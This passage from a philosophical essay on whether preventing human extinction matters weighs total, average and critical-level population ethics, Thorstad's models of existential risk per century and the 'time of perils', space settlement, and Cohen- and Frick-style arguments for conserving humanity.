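On the critical-level view, as on the total view, the larger future matters ten thousand times as much. Whether it is a gain or a loss depends on where we set the critical level. Mogensen thinks that if we set it high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the lives of most animals would fall below it, as would those of Hanson's spurs and possibly those of many people alive today.

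A positive critical level can also make it better to add unhappy people than happy ones. With a level of 20, adding one person at −1 makes the world worse by 21, while adding three people at 10 makes it worse by 30. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* lists this kind of preference among the counterintuitive implications that philosophers may have to accept to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

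On the average view, survival is valuable in this example, but the size of the future hardly matters. The first trillion people raise the average from 10 to 28.2, and nearly ten thousand trillion more raise it by less than two points. Survival helps only because future people are better off than past people. If the future people also had a well-being of 10, their existence would make no difference.

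Parfit objected that, on the average view, creating people who suffer terribly can make the world better. He imagined a world where most people's lives are much worse than nothing, and where any children they have will suffer slightly less. Having children would raise the average and so, on this view, improve the world. Most specialists find this extremely implausible. But when Mogensen and colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to favour adding unhappy people if that raised the average. When asked in the abstract, people tended to rate this as mildly bad, with a mean of 3.31 on a scale where 1 is very bad and 4 is neutral.

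The average-view figures in the table also count only humans. If we include wild animals, and perhaps creatures on other planets, even a very long human future might contain only a small fraction of all the beings who ever live. Tarsney and Thomas show that average and variable-value views then rank outcomes roughly as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the average well-being of the other beings. A larger human future would again be better or worse roughly in proportion to its size. If most wild animals have lives not worth living, as some researchers fear, the critical level would be negative, and adding slightly bad human lives could count as an improvement.

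### If we are unsure which view is right

Each of these views has implications that are hard to accept. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, argues that this is to be expected, because impossibility theorems show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions most of us find compelling. To her, choosing a theory seems to come down to choosing which intuition we are least unwilling to give up. Knutsson (2024) disagrees, and does not find population ethics especially difficult.

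Someone who remains unsure might still accept the expansion argument's conclusion because so much is at stake if the total view is true. Greaves and Ord develop this idea by applying expected value to moral theories, using our confidence in each theory as its probability.

Weighing the total and average views by our confidence in each requires a common scale, as Greaves and Ord show by comparing four people at well-being level 50 with sixteen at level 25. The larger group has 200 more units of total well-being, but its average is 25 points lower. If we have equal confidence in the two views and count one point of average well-being as worth one unit of total well-being, the larger group wins by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. Nothing in either theory justifies that exchange rate, and if a point were worth a million units, the smaller group would win.

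In large enough populations, however, the total view wins whatever the exchange rate, as long as the rate does not itself depend on the size of the population. Suppose we are 99% confident in the average view and 1% confident in the total view, and that one point of average well-being is worth r units of total well-being. We are considering whether to add one person at 5 to a population of N people whose average is 10. This raises the total by 5 and lowers the average by 5 ÷ (N + 1). Adding the person has the higher expected value as long as

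0.01 × 5 > 0.99 × r × 5 ÷ (N + 1),

which holds whenever N + 1 is greater than 99r. Even if r is a million, a population of 100 million is large enough for the 1% to outweigh the 99%.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with the view that this counts against the method, since it lets a theory we think almost certainly false determine what we do. But they find the alternatives worse. If we followed the theory we find most credible, and our confidence in it were only 10%, we could choose an option that we were 90% sure was much worse than another.

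MacAskill and colleagues have proposed preventing this kind of domination by rescaling the theories so that each one's values vary by the same amount across the available options. When there are only two options, every theory that ranks one above the other then has the same amount at stake, so the view that holds 99% of our confidence determines the choice. The drawback is that two theories in which we are equally confident count equally, even if the choice barely matters on one and matters enormously on the other.

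Bramble rejects the appeal to uncertainty for a different reason. He thinks the claim that happy lives add value is so unlikely to be true that we should ignore it even when trillions of lives are at stake. That is a lot of confidence to base on his examples, especially since he has to deny that creating a miserable being is bad in itself.

The approach is also less useful to people who think added lives are incommensurate. Greaves and Ord set aside theories on which some outcomes cannot be ranked, because it is unclear how to include them in the calculation. They therefore leave out the version of neutrality that best withstands Frick's example.

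Even among the theories they include, a critical-level view may dominate. If we have confidence p in the total view and otherwise believe in a critical level of c, maximising expected value leads us to act roughly as if the critical level were (1 − p) × c. With equal confidence in the total view and in a critical level of 40, we would act as if the level were 20. Adding 10¹⁶ people with a well-being of 30 would then be an enormous gain, but adding the same number with a well-being of 10 would be an equally large loss.

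## Will the future be long, large and good?

Even if an additional good life makes the world better, the expansion argument still needs two empirical claims: that a very large number of people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and that most of them will have good lives. Bostrom and Newberry estimated how many people the future could hold, but how many we should expect also depends on how long humanity lasts, and surviving the dangers of one century does not remove those of the next.

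### If the risk never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

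v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Many people who worry about extinction believe the risk this century is close to 20%. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate for extinction by 2100 at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19%.

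Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we do survive it, we gain v for the century itself and v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v ÷ r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk makes the cut more likely to save us but also shortens the future we can expect, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half the value of a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v, the value of one century. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but most projects could remove only a tiny part of the risk at best. If a century contains ten billion lives,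 cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level is worth a hundredth of a life.

High risk looks even worse for the argument when the cut is measured in percentage points. A cut of one point is worth 0.5v if the risk starts at 2%, but only 0.05v if it starts at 20%.

The model assumes that later centuries are no more valuable than ours, which might seem unfair to the expansion argument because they may have more people, or happier ones. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad considers three kinds of growth. The nth century from now might be worth n times as much as this one (linear growth), n² times (quadratic) or n³ times (cubic, roughly what we would expect if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed). The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, in multiples of v.

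| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth can make reducing extinction risk astronomically valuable, but only if the risk is low. The figures for cubic growth also assume that growth starts immediately. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has only about one chance in 800 of lasting three thousand years, so rapid settlement that began then would add little value.

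Reducing the risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth adds the value of five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

People who think extinction risk is high today can still claim that reducing it has astronomical value if they also think the risk will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

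Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. A 1% relative cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%, which raises our chance of surviving it by 0.002. Surviving is worth v for this century and 999v for the safer centuries that follow, so the cut is worth 0.002 × 1,000v = 2v. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.01v, or 1/200 as much.

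In this example, a higher risk today does make reducing it more valuable. If this century's risk were 2% instead of 20%, a 1% relative cut would be worth 0.2v instead of 2v. A high estimate of today's risk therefore strengthens the expansion argument only when combined with great confidence that the risk will be low in later centuries.

The dangerous period also has to be short. The next table, from Thorstad, gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries and then falls. The values are again in multiples of v. (His text gives one of them as 160 where the table, correctly, has 16.)

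| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

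Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. But someone who reasons with expected value does not have to believe it, only to give it some probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. A 1% cut is worth 0.1 × 2v + 0.9 × 0.01v, or about 0.21v, which is 21 times its value if the risk never falls. If the risk has the same 10% chance of falling to one in a million instead, the cut is worth about 200v. To keep the value of risk reduction modest, a critic has to think that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, not just unproven. However, almost all of the expected value would come from a future that the person does not expect to happen.

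### What could bring the risk down

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord imagines humanity as a young person who may grow up to be more patient, prudent and united. *High risk, low reward* examines how much difference this could make, using unity as an example. India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so a single global body would govern less than seven times as many people as either government does now. By comparison, reducing a risk from 20% to 0.1% requires a two-hundredfold cut.

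That comparison is loose, since caring seven times as much about a danger could reduce it by much more or much less than a factor of seven. Unity would also remove some dangers directly, such as nuclear war between rival states. But Thorstad is right that hoping for wisdom is a weak argument until somebody explains how better institutions would lead to permanent safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has offered a more detailed argument based on an economic model. Society divides its workers and research between producing things to consume and producing safety. Existential risk rises with consumption, C, and falls with safety, H, in proportion to

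C^ε ÷ H^β,

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should devote more of their effort to safety. If consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety lowers it, the best allocation of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Risk first rises and then falls, just as some economists think pollution does as countries grow rich.

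Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. People who estimate high risks mostly worry about engineered diseases and AI systems that escape human control, and these dangers come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one now would be a bad idea. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result describes what societies would do if they allocated resources optimally. In practice, a country that pays for safety receives only part of the benefit, so each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

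Thorstad sets aside a further possibility, that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. This is a large omission, because many people who think this century is unusually dangerous think so because of AI. If superintelligence arrives, risk afterwards could be very different from today's. But an entity powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe could also make its own mistakes permanent.

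### Three errors in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known estimates overstate the value of reducing risk, even if we accept the total view.

He thinks the first error is to consider the total risk over a very long period instead of the risk in each century. Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would save an expected hundred million lives depends on the reduction giving humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of living out its billion years on Earth. For humanity to have even that chance of surviving ten million centuries at a constant level of risk, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, some hundred thousand times lower than 20%. A tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century, and people living now have little control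 over most of those centuries.

Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading, not false. If humanity will be very safe after this century, as the time of perils hypothesis holds, a small reduction in this century's risk raises the chance of lasting a billion years by nearly the same amount, and Bostrom's multiplication is valid. How misleading the claim is depends on whether that hypothesis is true.

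The second error is to ignore other risks when valuing a reduction in one risk. A person saved from one fatal disease gains less if they have several others. Thorstad's example is an analysis by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% in every century. They assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, based on a population of ten billion lasting a million years on Earth, and used three methods to estimate how often such catastrophes would happen. The table shows the lowest cost per year of life saved under each method. The third column adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes together, and the last also assumes that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century.

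| Highest estimate of biological catastrophes per century | Original cost | With 20% total risk | And only this century's risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.00008 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Together, the two corrections multiply the programme's cost per year of life saved by about two thousand. The best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100. On the original figures, the programme costs less than that under all three methods, but after both corrections it costs more under all three.

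These results are sensitive to the total risk. At 1% per century, the lowest cost in the second row rises to $1,800 if the programme works only in this century. It stays at $18 if the programme works in every century, because the expected gain then happens to match the one Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

The third error is to confuse the number of people a place could support with the number who will probably live there. Worldwide, women now have an average of about 2.3 children, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and in many countries the average is well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. Each generation would then be about 83% as large as the one before, so all future generations together would be only about five times as large as the present one, however long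 the series continued. Geruso and Spears calculate that only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill has described a future of 50 million billion people on Earth, which is about two million times as many.

Nobody can be confident that birth rates will stay low for centuries. Communities with large families could make up a growing share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in high-fertility communities too, that children do not always share their parents' wish for a large family, and that washing machines and fertility treatment have not reversed the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will grow until it fills the available space, but weaker reasons to rule it out. On the total view, even a small chance of such growth could outweigh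 the twenty or thirty billion lives in the projection.

If the projection is roughly right, encouraging people to have children could add as many future lives as preventing extinction. Thorstad also points out that digital minds designed to value expansion might be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. Someone who cares mainly about the number of future lives might therefore want to promote such minds, even at the expense of future humans.

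### How long our influence lasts

Thorstad's simple model leaves out space settlement, which supplies nearly all the lives in the largest estimates. Tarsney includes it when he compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health. His formula for the expected value of reducing risk is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the amount by which the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Settlement then begins and spreads at a speed s, and n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t more years. E is the value produced each year on Earth, and S is the value produced each year around each settled star. The yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit of having survived is r. These events include later catastrophes and the rise of another intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place if we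 had died out. The chance that no such event has happened in those t years is e^(−rt).

Tarsney deliberately chooses many assumptions that weaken the case for reducing risk. He supposes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports an average of 300 million people.

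With these figures, reducing existential risk does more good than public health if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. Its value rises quickly as r falls below that level, because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. This makes the stars' total expected value roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by about sixteen.

If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the argument is much weaker. The number of stars we occupy would not grow, and reducing risk would do more good only if r were below about one in 80 million per year. That threshold depends heavily on how much the money achieves. If a million dollars raised our chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future Solar System produced a hundred times as much value as the Earth does now, the threshold would be 0.6% per year.

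Thorstad thinks Tarsney's settlers move on too quickly. People who have just arrived on a planet with plenty of resources have little reason to leave. If they take a thousand years to fill it before travelling five light-years to the next star, settlement spreads at only half a percent of the speed of light. The threshold for r then drops to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145% per century.

Uncertainty about the future, however, strengthens the case for reducing risk. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that humanity will ever settle the stars and, if it does, only one chance in a thousand that r will be as low as one in a million per year. Tarsney calculates that spending on reducing risk would still be worth at least 47 times as much as spending on public health. Most of that value depends on this one-in-a-million combination and on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference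 to humanity's survival.

Some people think we shouldn't let such small probabilities decide what we do. Tarsney has developed a theory that sometimes lets us ignore them, depending on how uncertain we are about everything else of value in the world. He considers cases like this one borderline under that theory, but thinks our uncertainty is probably great enough to require us to favour reducing existential risk.

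### Would settling space make us safer?

Settlement might also make humanity's future longer by lowering the risk of extinction. A disaster that destroys life on one planet could leave people alive on others. *High risk, low reward* discusses the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who argues that colonising space is the only realistic way for humanity to survive in the long run. Sagan believed that every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars.

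The argument that settling other planets would make humanity safer is strongest for natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Eliminating every natural risk would therefore lower his total only from 16.67% to 16.66%.

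It is less clear that a colony on Mars would protect us from the dangers that make up most of Ord's estimate. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars, and so might people who wanted to spread an engineered disease. An early colony would also need supplies from Earth. Settlements around other stars would be safer, because nothing can travel faster than light and their inhabitants could have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad objects that this protection is many millennia away. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving even one millennium.

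Settlement could also create new dangers. Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres among those who have argued that it could increase existential risk, for example by leading to war. Settlers able to move asteroids for mining could also aim them at an enemy's planet. Communities separated by light-years would find it hard to check each other's intentions or enforce a treaty, so each might have reason to build weapons in case the others did.

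Each of these arguments is strongest at a different distance. Planets close enough to supply and govern each other can suffer many of the same disasters, while distant ones are better protected from each other's accidents but harder to keep at peace. Settling a few nearby planets does not look like a quick way out of a time of perils, even if a civilization spread across the galaxy might eventually be very hard to destroy.

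### Is the future good on balance?

The calculations so far assume that the average century is good. If v were negative, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f would still be worth fv, but fv would be a loss, and a longer or larger future would be worse.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz have argued that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. Jacy Reese Anthis is much less confident that humanity's expansion would be good.

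One reason for optimism is that people try to improve their own lives and usually care at least a little about others. As technology gives them more control over the world, we might expect the world to contain more of what they want. Very few people want suffering for its own sake. Most of the suffering humans cause is a side effect of getting something else, and a richer civilization might find ways to get the same thing without the suffering. People who can grow meat cheaply from cells, for example, have less reason to confine animals.

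The treatment of farmed animals is also a reason for pessimism. Humans have become much richer and more powerful over the past century, and they have used some of that power to raise tens of billions of animals a year, many of them in very poor conditions. Few people want the animals to suffer, but that has not prevented it. If ten billion people each had a well-being of 10 and thirty billion farmed animals each had a well-being of −4, the people's total would be 100 billion and the animals' would be −120 billion. The world as a whole would then be worse than nothing, even though every person in it was happy. Different numbers could reverse the result, and nobody knows how to measure a chicken's well-being on the same scale as a person's.

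Wild animals make the comparison harder still. Most of them would go on living if humans died out, so the comparison depends on how humans change their lives. If most wild animals suffer more than they flourish, humans might make things better by replacing their habitats or eventually finding ways to help them, but would make things worse by taking ecosystems to other planets. If most wild animals have good lives, destroying their habitats is a further harm of human survival. Tarsney avoids the question by assuming that animals on Earth would be about equally well off in total with or without a civilization here, though he notes that one could argue that civilization makes them better or worse off.

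In the largest futures, digital minds could matter much more than people or animals. Estimates that include them usually assume they live about as well as healthy people do today. But their creators may be able to copy them easily, put them to work and delete them when the work is finished. If such minds can suffer and have no legal protection, their position could resemble that of farmed animals, in far greater numbers. If they have no experiences, they may add no well-being, and most of the lives in those estimates would then not count toward the future's value. Alternatively, their creators might design them to enjoy their lives, which could make the future better than any purely human one.

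Even people who are unsure whether the future will be good have a reason to want humanity to survive, known as option value. Extinction is irreversible, while survivors can learn more and decide later whether to expand, change course or stop.

A simple example shows how much it can matter. Suppose there is an equal chance that the future will be worth 100 or −120. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, so extinction looks slightly better. Now suppose that later generations would recognise a bad future in advance and prevent it in a fraction q of the cases where one was coming, leaving a value of zero. The expected value becomes

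50 − 60 × (1 − q),

which is positive if q is greater than one in six.

But option value helps only if later generations know that the future will be bad, care enough to prevent it and are able to do so. These conditions are least likely to hold in the worst futures. A tyranny that benefits from suffering will not want to end it, and a society that does not believe its digital workers can suffer will not know there is a problem. Even knowledge may not be enough, since animal farming continues although many people know how the animals live.

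Settling the stars would make it harder to change course, because no single government could control settlements that took years or centuries to reach. Distance might protect settlements from each other's disasters, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stop the cruel ones.

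## The conservation argument: keeping what is already valuable

The expansion argument depends on the future being long, full of people and good to live in. Arguments from conservation start from the value of what already exists. If humanity is valuable now, we may have a reason to keep it going, even if adding happy people does not make the world better.

The idea that we should keep valuable things becomes controversial when keeping them means doing without better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a Marxist and was not defending any conservative party. One of his favourite examples of something worth preserving was All Souls, his Oxford college.

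Suppose a museum can melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should approve. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's complaint that such exchanges treat the old statue as a mere “vessel of aesthetic value”. Cohen thinks we should care about the statue itself, not only about the beauty it contains. The complaint is even stronger when it concerns people. Nebel notes that classical utilitarianism can require us to end one person's worthwhile life to create another life worth living.

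Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. In personal valuing, you value a thing because of its special relation to you. A chipped mug that your grandmother drank from may be precious to you even though a stranger has no reason to want it. In particular valuing, you value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and anybody can do that. A traveller from another galaxy with no ties to us could value humanity in this way. A moral reason to prevent extinction should apply even to people who feel no bond with the rest of humanity, so the conservation argument needs particular valuing. Cohen also briefly considers a third idea, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to suit us.

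Cohen did not think we should always keep valuable things. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains his essay, calls the bias "non-absolute". Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an early version of the essay in which Cohen declined to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. He thought we have some reason to keep the statue, but he did not say how much better the new one would have to be to justify melting down the old one.

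### From valuing humanity to keeping it

Frick uses this way of thinking to explain why humanity should survive. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. The appropriate response to something with final value includes caring that it continues to exist.
3. Therefore we have a reason to care that humanity continues to exist, and to try to sustain it.

According to Mogensen, Frick supports the first premise by pointing to humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. No other animal we know of proves theorems, writes novels or argues about justice.

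The argument needs the premise that humanity as a whole is valuable, not just each human being. Everyone now alive will die, and caring about them gives us a reason to help them live longer, but not a reason to want successors for them. We can't infer the value of humanity from the value of its members, because a group of admirable strangers in a lift is not itself admirable. The better evidence is that humanity has produced things no individual could, such as languages, legal systems and physics. These took many generations to build, and they last only as long as new people learn them.

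The second premise relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means seeing yourself as having reasons to respond to it in certain ways, including cherishing and preserving it. If someone claims to love a forest but shrugs at the news that loggers will clear it tomorrow, we will doubt that she loved it.

Valuing humanity is a reason to sustain it but not to multiply people, just as valuing a forest is a reason to protect it but not to plant a second one. Humanity can last only if some people have children, so a reason to sustain it is also a reason for new people to exist. That reason comes from the value of humanity, not from any benefit to the new people or any value their happiness adds, and it applies only until there are enough of them to keep humanity going. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can therefore still want humanity to survive.

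Frick does not need Cohen's full thesis. An asteroid that killed everyone would not put anything better in our place, so even a museum director willing to melt down the statue could agree that the asteroid would destroy something valuable for nothing. Frick does take from Cohen the idea that we should care about the valuable thing itself. Without that idea, humanity's value would look like a quantity, and two humanities would be better than one.

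### Rhinos and jazz

James Lenman, who thinks it does not matter exactly when humanity dies out, raised two objections to this kind of argument. Most of us would like there to be more generations of white rhinos. His first objection is that if this would be good, having more white rhinos now should also be good, because a rhino born next century is worth no more than an extra one born today. Yet few people think we should breed as many as the savannah can hold.

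Frick can reply that our concern is for the species. Another generation continues the species, while extra rhinos in the present generation do not, unless there are so few that the species might die out. Suppose one plan would give us 10,000 rhinos at a time for ten generations, and another 1,000 at a time for a hundred generations. Both produce 100,000 rhinos in total, so someone who wants as many rhinos as possible has no reason to prefer either plan. Someone who cares about the species has a good reason to choose the second.

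This reply works against the rhino objection as it stands, but it leaves open what we want more of. If everyone on Earth could hibernate for nine hundred years out of every thousand, without ageing or noticing the gap, humanity would last ten times as long by the calendar, but hardly anyone would think we had gained anything. So how long humanity exists can't in itself be what matters. A defender could say that we value humanity as a living thing and therefore want it to have more life, in the form of more generations. But then the amount of life matters, and the defender has to explain why each new generation adds to it and each additional person in the same generation does not.

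One explanation for caring more about later generations than about crowded ones is that later generations can build on earlier ones, whereas people on two planets that never communicate can't learn from each other. This explanation would appeal to the admirers of ideal goods whom Parfit describes. It also implies that we have less reason to sustain a humanity that repeats the same century, with the same songs and unsolved problems, for a million years.

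Lenman's second objection uses jazz as an example. Jazz is valuable, but nobody regrets that the sixteenth century had none, so Lenman asks why it would be a loss if the twenty-sixth century had none either.

On an account like Frick's, we have a reason to keep something only once it exists. People in the sixteenth century had no reason to preserve jazz, because there was no jazz yet. Similarly, you probably don't mourn the years before you met your closest friend, but you would mind very much if the friendship ended.

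The sixteenth century could not have had jazz. Jazz grew out of the blues and ragtime among Black musicians in New Orleans, and the same notes played in 1550 would have been some other kind of music. This may explain why we don't regret its absence then, but it gives us no reason to care whether jazz survives. To supply that reason, Frick needs a real difference between a valuable thing that has not yet begun and one that comes to an end.

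Lenman could say that this difference itself needs defending. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that because we don't mind the ages before our birth, we shouldn't mind the ages after our death. Most people still do, which shows that Frick's attitude is common, but it could still be mistaken.

### Do we want to keep things, or just to have them ahead of us?

Cases like the statue are weak evidence for Cohen's thesis, because people who want the most valuable outcome can often give the same answer. Reuben Sass points out that they can count historical significance as part of a thing's final value. Suppose the old statue's beauty is worth 100, and its three centuries in the town square add another 20. A new statue whose beauty is worth 105 would then be less valuable, so we would not need any special bias to keep the old one.

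*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that our judgments about Cohen's cases do not favour his thesis over more standard views about value. It then describes a better test, the Mirrored Histories case. A woman wakes up with no memory. She knows that a certain object, valuable for its own sake, exists for the same length of time in each of two possible histories. In the first, the object existed in the past and is now gone, while in the second, it exists now and will continue into the future. The test is whether she has a reason to hope that she is in the second history.

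The object is the same in both histories and lasts equally long, so neither history ranks higher if we rank them by the value they contain. If the woman has a reason to hope that the object still exists, then, it can't be that the world would contain more value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* concludes that, for anyone who shares Cohen's attitude, the case supports his thesis over a wide range of other views, but adds that it also suggests a different explanation for judgments that look conservative.

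One possibility is that people care more about the future than about the past. Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or is about to have a painful one-hour operation. Most of us would hope to have already had the ten-hour operation, even though it involved more pain. If people also prefer good things to be in the future, the woman's hope may have nothing to do with keeping anything.

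We can test this by changing the case so that the object does not exist yet. In the first history, a great cathedral stood for five hundred years and is now gone. In the second, nobody has built it yet, but it will soon go up and stand for five hundred years. Many people would probably still hope for the second history. If they hope for it as strongly as before, the fact that the object already existed made no difference in the original case. The same preference would explain why it does not trouble us that the sixteenth century had no jazz, but would trouble us if jazz disappeared in the future.

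To find out whether people want to keep things, we have to hold the future fixed. Suppose an old cathedral could stand for another five hundred years, or it could collapse tonight and an equally beautiful one could replace it for the same period. Concern for the future can't explain a preference for the old one, but its history can. To remove history as well, suppose that builders finished the first cathedral this morning. If it collapsed tonight and an identical one replaced it, at no cost and with nobody hurt, many people would hardly care.

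These cases suggest that much of our concern for buildings and works of art comes from their history and from our preference for the future. People are different, since replacing one newborn baby with another would be horrifying even though both have almost no history. But a baby has interests of its own, and it is unclear whether humanity does.

Humanity is much more like the old cathedral than the new one, which supports the conservation argument. Humanity has about three hundred thousand years of history, which would give it great value even if Cohen's thesis were false. Sass thinks our reasons to preserve historically significant things may be especially strong relative to their value. If the concern is for the future in general, the argument becomes less conservative, because humanity's survival would still matter, but the arrival of something new and equally valuable might matter just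 as much.

### Three forms of conservatism

Even if people want to keep valuable things, they may not have a good reason to. Nebel distinguishes three views on whether they have one, and these apply to humanity in quite different ways.

Nebel calls Cohen's answer existential conservatism. It holds that if an existing thing is valuable apart from its usefulness, we have a reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. Nebel doubts that this follows from Cohen's point about vessels. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. You may value both dresses for their own sake, but Nebel does not find it obvious that you have more to regret than if both had been merely useful.

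Existential conservatism also seems to imply that we should keep too much. A chalk drawing on a pavement can be beautiful, but we have no reason to make it last forever. We also have no reason to prolong one pleasant sensation when we could have a better one instead. Another problem is that the view gives us no reason to bring back what we have lost. Scholars might be able to recover the missing second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* by destroying a forgery that had some value. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do it, but existential conservatism gives them a reason only to keep the forgery. If humanity had died out and someone could revive it from frozen embryos, existential conservatism would give them no reason to try.

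The chalk drawing is also a problem for Frick's second premise, because if some valuable things are none the worse for ending, he has to show that humanity is not one of them. Mogensen mentions Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. Perhaps humanity should likewise stop at its peak. But we can judge Coppola's career as a whole because it is one person's work, whereas human history has no single author and has many peaks in different fields. Even if physics has passed its best days, for example, someone writing the first good novel in her language has no reason to stop.

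Under the second form, Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism, we have a reason to preserve something if we value it and it is worth valuing. Scheffler thinks that valuing requires attachment, and that we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. This explains why we favour existing things over possible replacements, which nobody has encountered yet. It also accounts for the chalk drawing, since part of what we value about the drawing is that it will fade.

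Under attitudinal conservatism, a person's reason to preserve something depends on whether that person values it. But Nebel, who does not value opera, thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily save it. We would also have reason to protect a magnificent ecosystem that nobody had discovered. The problem is worse for extinction, because the people most likely to cause it deliberately may be those who place no value on humanity, and attitudinal conservatism gives them no reason to refrain.

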